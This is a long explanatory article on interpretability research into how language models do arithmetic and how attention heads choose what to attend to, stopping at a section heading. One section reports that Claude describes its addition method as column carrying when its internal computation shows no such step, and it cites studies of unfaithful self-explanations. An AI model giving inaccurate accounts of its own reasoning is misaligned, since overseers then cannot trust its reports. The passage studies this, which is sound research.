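### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token, so the model must produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers compute the answer. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average value, Llama 3 8B kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

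Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but several can do so together. For example, a neuron for the range 150 to 180 and one for answers ending in 8 would jointly favour 158, 168 and 178. A neuron for the range 140 to 165 would then favour 158 over the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

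They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The test was fairly lenient, since it required only a 60 per cent overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that fitted the heuristic. Interventions are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other prompts. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero.

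Nikankin and colleagues also found that prompts Llama got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. In the modular network, by contrast, a general method replaced memorised answers.

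The heuristics are not tied to one problem format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a compact set of neurons in three Llama 3 models that were used for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. Because the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the right answer, the result is stronger evidence for a shared way of expressing answers across formats than for any explanation of why the original run failed.

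### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described almost the same models in terms closer to the modular network. They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. In each model, the vector for a number a was roughly a weighted combination of a itself and its position on four circles:

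a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that moves round a circle while also moving steadily along a line traces a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a generalised helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period T | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
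| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

On the largest circle, 95 is only 3.6 degrees from 94, so a small error would give the wrong number. The smaller circles separate neighbouring answers much more clearly.

The researchers tested the helix by patching a prompt that had a different first number, replacing the vector at that number with the helix for the original one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, depending on the layer, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with a similar number of terms.

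In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values from helix-based formulas preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance the model had with the real inputs.

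The 75 per cent tests a proposed formula for the neurons' inputs, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' 96 per cent shows that they found the right components, whatever those components do. Both groups ran their patching experiments only on sums the model got right, which may hide the causes of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with a name. They found that circuits that reproduced at least 97.3 per cent of the model's correct choices reproduced only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors.

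The helix and heuristics accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, but it also detects one position on the circle of period 10. The accounts differ mainly on how the model gets from the helices for the two numbers being added to the helix for the sum. Multiplying cosines and sines, as the modular network does, would be something like an algorithm, while "bag of heuristics" would better describe many neurons that each handle one region of the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use trigonometric identities but could not isolate that step. They also found weaker evidence for the helix of the sum in Llama than in the other two models.

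Periodic number representations alone do not show whether a model does arithmetic by a general method or a set of heuristics. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them across many kinds of language model, but the geometry that makes remainders easy to read appeared only under particular training conditions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides causal evidence that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts that to February in later layers. Transferring activations between ordinary sums and calendar questions had predictable effects.

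### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had two main paths:

- On the path for size, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 fed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

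The paths combined to give 95. An estimate near 92 is enough because any ten consecutive numbers contain only one that ends in 5. If the estimate covers 88 to 97, for example, the answer has to be 95. No step in the graph carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

The last-digit step is a memorised fact, much like the 6 + 9 = 15 that children learn, but it applies to many sums. Among the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9.

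The same feature was also active in texts that were not about arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a list of references, the feature helped Claude predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. A memorised citation could explain the first prediction but not the change. Features of this kind can also supply a value for a later step, such as the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3.

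### What the model writes about its method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same size and last-digit features as before. Claude was right that 6 and 9 matter together, but it described a carry that was not in the graph and left out the estimate of the sum's size.

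Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but its own way of adding developed during training without being described to it, so the two need not match. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations sometimes systematically misdescribe what determined their decisions, and investigates whether training can correct this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection.

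*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view, counting an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. It finds that models' explanations often do. Claude's account of carrying could do well on this standard because it correctly predicts the answer to most two-digit sums, even though it is wrong about how Claude reaches them. Carrying and Claude's actual method would differ mainly in which sums they get wrong, since a rough estimate fails most easily when the sum is close to a boundary.

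### Is this reasoning?

The evidence fits all three kinds of method, in different systems or at different times:

| Method | What it covers | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | One sum | The modular network early in training |
| Heuristic | Many sums with a property in common | Neurons in Llama, Pythia and GPT-J, and Claude's last-digit features |
| General procedure | Every sum in the domain | The modular network after grokking |

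Claude adds by looking up the last digit and estimating the size of the sum. This counts against the claim that it follows the general rule for addition, but not against the narrower claim that it reasons internally. People also look up 6 + 9 when they add in columns, but they combine the look-ups exactly with a rule for carrying, and Claude's graph shows an estimate in place of that rule. The evidence for internal reasoning is that "ends in 5" is an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer as a separate item, the same features produce it in unrelated contexts, and changing them changes the answer as predicted.

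Correct answers alone cannot show which method a model uses. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle applies equally to people, so it is not by itself a reason to think that models lack the rule for addition, but it does suggest testing them on sums that a heuristic would get wrong.

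### Where the methods fail

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) examines carrying in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write numbers one digit at a time from the left. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, a model needs to know whether the tens will produce a carry. They will, since 4 + 9 = 13. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The paper proposes that the models look only one digit ahead and guess in such cases.

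The paper predicts that this heuristic gets the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 per cent that the models scored. But the calculation treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs 10 per cent of the time, so guessing in those cases would give 95 per cent accuracy. The location of the errors is more convincing evidence than the similar accuracy. In separate tests of different kinds of carry, the models struggled with the first digit specifically when the tens added up to 9. The heuristic also predicts the decline in accuracy when there are more numbers to add, because larger carries make more digit sums ambiguous.

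*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible cause of such errors in Qwen3-4B, tested on sums of three 10-digit numbers. The model seems to represent a carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the quantity for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. A little noise wouldn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it could push the estimate past 2 and make the resulting digit wrong by one. Errors did cluster near these thresholds. Probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote the wrong one, and the researchers used the probes' output to correct some of the mistakes.

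Larger models made similar errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error were common. In one, the model shifted one number relative to the other. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9 per cent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

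The carrying errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent and there are 20 such columns, the model gets them all right about 67 per cent of the time. The shifts seemed to come partly from tokenisation. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

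These models are no longer the strongest, and Bie and colleagues think tools or targeted training could probably fix the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro already did much better when it could run code, usually by adding the numbers with a short Python script. Better results with code do not show that the method inside a single forward pass has become general.

Further training on addition lets a small model add longer numbers, but its accuracy still drops sharply beyond the lengths it trained on. Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B on numbers of up to 30 digits. It got 98.6 per cent of sums right within that range, 13.6 per cent with one or two extra digits, and 2.3 per cent with three or four. Qwen3-0.6B did better when the researchers marked which digits belonged in the same column, but after training on up to 20 digits, its accuracy still fell from 91.8 to 34.2 per cent with three or four extra.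 In Llama 3.2 1B, a different aid raised a probe's accuracy at decoding the last digit of the sum from 12.7 to 84.8 per cent, but the model's performance on longer numbers still collapsed. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers are also harder to represent, so the failures may not come from the adding procedure alone.

The way a model is trained can determine whether it learns a workable method for multiplication. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The model learned to combine distant digits, as multi-digit multiplication requires. Standard next-token training had not taught transformers to do this, although the architecture allows it.

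## How features decide where attention looks, 2025 to 2026

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku treated every attention pattern as fixed, so they left out how the model chooses which tokens to attend to, which is often the most important step. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. The edge shows that attention carried the name forward, but not why any head attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, called explaining this choice the core remaining problem in the study of attention. Its example was a multiple-choice question, where the interesting part of the computation is choosing which option to attend to.

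In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. They call the method QK attribution.

### From one score to many feature pairs

Leaving out the division by √dₖ, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where W = W_QᵀW_K. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the two vectors as sums of features:

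xᵢ = Σₐ fₐuₐ + b + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σ꜀ g꜀u꜀ + b + eⱼ

Here fₐ and g꜀ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, uₐ and u꜀ are their directions, b is the autoencoder's constant offset (the bias), and eᵢ and eⱼ are the parts it fails to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives

sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ꜀ fₐg꜀(uₐᵀWu꜀) + Σₐ fₐ(uₐᵀWb) + Σ꜀ g꜀(bᵀWu꜀) + bᵀWb + terms containing eᵢ or eⱼ

The head's matrices determine uₐᵀWu꜀, the weight of that pair of features. The third sum combines the query-side bias with key-side features, so it measures how much those features raise or lower the score regardless of what the current position contains. The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can sort them by size, identify the largest pairs, and see how much of the score comes from the error terms.

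In an example with invented numbers, the query contains the features "a name is needed" with strength 2 and "a place is needed" with strength 1. Token A has a name feature of strength 3, and token B has a place feature of strength 2. The weight is 1 for the name pair and 0.5 for the place pair, and all other terms are zero.

| Change | Score for A | Score for B | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|
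| None | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 99% |
| Remove A's name feature | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Remove "a name is needed" from the query | 0 | 1 | 27% |

Removing either half of the name pair has the same effect, because A's name feature adds 6 to the score only when the query asks for a name. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a forum post on a forerunner of the method, points out that encoding queries and keys separately would reveal the concepts on each side but not how they interact.

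### Which head carried the information

A model has many heads, and most of their scores have no bearing on a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge in the attribution graph, which they call its head loading. For an edge from feature s to feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀW_O W_V vₛ) · (attention of h from t's position to s's position)

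where aₛ and aₜ are the features' strengths and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 3 and the matrix term is 0.5 for each of two heads. If one head gives the source position 0.9 of its attention and the other gives it 0.1, their loadings are 2.7 and 0.3. A researcher would then look at the QK attributions of the first head.

This calculation requires the two features to be in neighbouring layers. If each layer has ten heads, information crossing three layers could pass through one head or none in each, giving 11³ = 1,331 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are, and they may describe only the prompt being analysed.

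### Why Claude copies "Sally"

The 2021 account of induction heads described them in terms of tokens and relied on the eigenvalues of matrices. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restated it in terms of features. For any feature X, let prev(X) mean that X was present at the previous token, and let say(X) be a feature that makes the model produce X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X) one position later. An induction head matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, then turns any feature Y at the matched position into say(Y). In a table of the weights for all query and key feature pairs, the large entries would lie on the diagonal, where X is paired with prev(X). This is why the eigenvalues in the earlier study were positive.

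The features that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude were broader than this scheme suggests. The heads that carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" mostly matched a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature for titles that precede names, which also responds to words such as "Mr". These heads then wrote a feature at "Sally" indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". This step therefore depended partly on the kinds of words involved, whereas in the small models it had looked like a rule about position.

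At the second "Aunt", the heads that retrieved "Sally" gave higher attention scores both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pair contribute to the score independently. "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. One score can therefore combine several separate tests of whether a position is relevant.

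To test this account, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. This was more precise than removing the feature from the residual stream. The name could still be copied, so its loss from the output must have come from the change in attention.

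### Opposites and multiple choice

Claude completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand". The original graph showed "small" features activating "large" features but did not explain the reversal. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post, had found heads in several open models whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". But an OV circuit is the same on every prompt, so it cannot explain why Claude reverses "petit" in this sentence but not in one about a small house.

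Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads were responsible for the step from small to large. Their attention scores depended on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and Claude began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

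For the multiple-choice case, the researchers asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A few attention heads selected option B. Their attention scores came from a "correct answer" feature on that option's tokens, which interacted with both the query's bias, which gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, and a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens that tendency. When the researchers reduced "correct answer" on option B and added it to option A or C, Claude's answer changed accordingly.

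"Correct answer" is an intermediate concept, like "Texas" in the Dallas example, and moving it changes the output as predicted. The experiment explains how Claude selects an option it has already marked as correct, but it leaves largely unexplained how Claude uses historical knowledge to mark that option. The graph suggests that features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hid the details.

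### Checking a statement without working out the answer

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues had expected Claude to recall "yellow" and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

In both the "yellow" and "red" versions, fairly similar features at "banana" fed the later features that led to the answer, but different attention heads carried them. What the researchers call concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and discordance heads did so when they clashed. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed Claude's answer from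 "Yes" to "No".

The same heads helped to check sums. When Claude judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature at "23" for numbers five apart interacted with "5". This interaction favoured the concordance heads, while replacing "5" with "6" favoured the discordance heads. Again the researchers saw no clear sign that Claude worked out the sum and then compared it with 23.

These examples complicate the argument that interacting features produce reasoning. The features do interact, with the predicted effect, but the interaction replaces the intermediate step a person might expect. A model can therefore check a statement correctly without first deriving the answer, so its ability to check answers is poor evidence of how it produces them.

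### What a list of pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains a score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. In the toy example, raising B's place feature from 2 to 12 would raise B's score to 6 and cut A's attention from 99 to 50 per cent, although no term in A's score would change. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to look for important competing positions by hand.

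Heads can also compensate for one another, which the researchers call the "hydra" effect. When they stopped one head from attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer sometimes seemed to take over. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. An experiment on a single head can therefore make a mechanism look less important than it is.

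Position is a further difficulty. Many models encode it by rotating queries and keys according to their place in the text, so the matrix W differs between pairs of positions. Features in the residual stream do not contain this information. Kamath and colleagues leave position out of the "Sally" example, although it should matter in a text that mentions two aunts.

Jermyn and colleagues also found evidence that a single head may be the wrong unit of analysis. They trained two replacements for an attention layer, one that let each feature draw on several heads and one that tied each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

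Another approach is to retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo to use as few attention links as possible while keeping their loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links active and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50, while OLMo kept 0.44 per cent and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. This suggests that much of the original attention was redundant. But the simpler circuits belong to the retrained models, and the originals may have solved the same tasks differently.

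### The same heads on ordinary text

An attention head that selects answers on one prompt may do something else on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head across a large body of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads that matched categories instead of tokens, but could not identify what these heads were comparing. Luger and colleagues found one that matches by rhyme. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest feature pair consisted of a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted another line break, as a literal induction head would, so only the matching was abstract.

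Other heads had more than one function. One early head that helps measure the length of a line also linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The feature pairs for years seemed to apply to any year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They could not have predicted this from the pairs, so a description based on a sensible list of features for several examples may still fail on the next one.

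The answer-selection head had a broader role. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, such as a label in a sentiment task or a speaker in a dialogue. Different features were active in each case. They were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but have not described it precisely enough to test.

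A third head attended to items that did not belong in a list. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. It did so because its query and key matrices made the vectors for a country and its own cities point in opposing directions. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 after the matrices had transformed them. For cities elsewhere, the average after the transformation was 0.01.

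In ordinary text, this head was much harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features at "a". The pair "Ivory Coast" and "Zambian" contributed most to the later head's score. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. When they used the other African countries instead, the median was 0.27, so a mismatch between the countries explains some of the original 0.87 but probably not all of it. Attention patterns can be misleading on their own because a head may respond, as this one did, to a feature that context has placed at a word rather than to the word itself.

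### Matching directions without a dictionary

QK attribution depends on an autoencoder, with all the doubts about whether its features belong to the model. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the matching directions in the queries and keys themselves. For each query q, they take a key k⁺ that has the property the query calls for and a key k⁻ that lacks it, with everything else kept the same as far as possible. They then calculate

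ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

Anything the two keys have in common cancels out. Suppose the queries for fruit are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the key for "apple" is (2, 1) and the key for "horse" is (0, 1). The average for "apple" is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and the average for "horse" has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their difference has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so only the first coordinates of the query and key remain. In larger cases, a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by importance, finds the query and key directions and how many there are.

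Lee and colleagues first tested this on a single trained head whose true features they knew. The method found the right number of dimensions when the head had enough room for all the features, but not when they were in superposition. They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Exchanging the components along these directions between two keys moved much of the attention from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal, while exchanging components along random directions had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other features.

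Another test listed nine objects in nine boxes, with statements such as "the jam is in box Z", and then asked about one object. A model can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. The same attention heads used both methods, with nine or ten dimensions for identity and two or three for order. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. In one example, the order component raised the score of one wrong box and the identity component raised the score of another. These errors would be hard to see in the final attention pattern.

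These results support the idea that attention works by matching features, and they don't depend on a learned dictionary, but researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead uses a head's weights alone to calculate the score between every pair of features in a dictionary. Researchers don't have to choose a property first with this method, but the results can include strong pairs that never occur together, like the unused links that Turner and colleagues found in Claude.

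### Tracing signals from head to head

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, directly account for competition between positions. Their method, ACC++, starts with one head attending from one token to another. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions and measures what each earlier component wrote along each direction. It then removes these contributions, called signals, from the calculation one at a time, most important first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Because this weight is measured after the softmax, a signal counts only if it favours the chosen token over its competitors. The method also handles rotary position embeddings and needs only one forward pass of the original model.

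The resulting circuits were much smaller than those from the previous version of the method. On the task of completing a sentence with the name of its indirect object, the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B shrank from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. In an automated test, short descriptions explained 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small better than chance, 50 per cent in Pythia 160M and 31 per cent in Gemma, the largest of the three models. A language model judged the descriptions, and the test only checked whether they did better than chance, so many that passed may still be imprecise.

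One head in GPT-2 copies the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second, but it uses different signals in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, that mark would be on the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A diagram that showed only which heads were active would leave out this difference.

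Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in the multilingual model mGPT. Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but the signals between those components depended mainly on the order of the names, and then on the language. Reuse of a head on different prompts is one sign of a general mechanism, but these results limit what researchers can conclude from it, because the same head may be responding to different evidence. ACC++ cannot show how general the whole computation is, because it does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

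Kamath, Luger and their colleagues worked mainly on a model whose weights are not public. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that list the main feature pairs behind each attention step. The graphs use a trained substitute for Qwen's attention layers, so the pairs still need testing on Qwen itself.

### Comparing positions on a curve

The features described so far each stand for a separate concept, such as "banana" or "correct answer". That description works less well for predicting line breaks, a task that provides some of the clearest evidence about attention. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which Scott Alexander cited in defence of next-token predictors, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Because Claude receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, it has to count the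 characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Claude predicted the line breaks well by the third line. They averaged its activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. Claude does not store the count along a straight line, although a linear probe could predict it accurately, with an R² of 0.985.

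The curve makes comparison possible. If a count and a width were single numbers, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising as the line grew longer, with no peak near the end. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of positions relative to the other. In a simplified version, put count i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and width k at 2k degrees, and let the head rotate the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters. The score is then

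s = cos(2(i + 5 − k)°)

For a width of 50, the score is 0.34 at character 10, 0.87 at character 30 and 1 at character 45, five characters before the limit. The same rotation works for a width of 80, where the score peaks at character 75. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do this with the real, more complicated curves and attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

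A single attention head does not measure precisely enough how many characters are left in a line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17 left. Claude uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes cases that a single head does not. In a late layer, features for the approaching limit combine with features for the expected next word, such as "aluminum", to activate a feature that predicts a line break if the word is too long to fit.

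Interventions confirmed the main parts of this account. Removing the six-dimensional space raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the part of the activation that encodes the count with the average for another count changed whether Claude broke the line. The mechanism is a good example of a general computation inside a forward pass because it calculates the number of characters remaining as an intermediate result and works for many line widths. Predicting line breaks is also a very common task in training text, which may be why the mechanism is so clean. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

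QK attribution helped to find the mechanism. The top pair for one head matched "the current character count is 35–50" with "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". The character-count feature is one of ten that together cover the whole range of counts, each responding to one stretch of the curve and overlapping with its neighbours, so the pair is not an interaction between two independent concepts. If the widths also had ten features, a list of pairs would contain 100 weights, all describing a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on explanations in terms of features. Their geometric description avoids it, but it took a lot of work and depended on knowing which quantity to measure, and a feature such as "name of an aunt" has no obvious scale.

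## Representations that take their meaning from the context, 2024 to 2026

Claude learned its curve for counting characters during training and can use it in any text. Training also fixed the meanings of features such as "Texas" and "name of an aunt". But a prompt can give a word a meaning it has nowhere else, for example by making "apple" the name of a square next to "bird" on an invented map. No association from the training data links the two squares, so a model that uses the new meaning correctly can't be recalling a stored answer. Such prompts help rule out shortcuts, a test the Dallas example did not pass, although a model could still copy from the prompt itself.

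### Familiar words on an invented map

*Structured In-Context Task Representations* reported in 2024 that language models reading sequences from an invented grid or ring develop internal representations of the same shape. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) described an experiment of this kind in detail. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid and generated a long list of words by a random walk between neighbouring squares. Llama 3.1 8B was given only this list and had to continue it.

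The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages differ most. As the list grew longer, the points formed a slightly distorted grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, consistent with their ordinary meanings, but on opposite sides by layer 26, consistent with their positions on the ring.

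Park and colleagues measured the change with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours' vectors move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and the researchers concluded that the model performs the task well because it has reorganised its representations.

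The existing meanings remained. When the researchers placed the days of the week in a shuffled order around a new ring, the first two principal components of the model's representations still showed the ordinary order, and the third and fourth showed the new one. The model's predictions nevertheless came to follow the new order.

Park and colleagues also tried to move the current word to another place on the map by changing its coordinates along the principal components. When they changed three components, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place 77 per cent of the time on the ring and 68 per cent on the grid, compared with 20 and 17 per cent without the change. They describe this as a real but incomplete causal role.

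### Copying as a rival explanation

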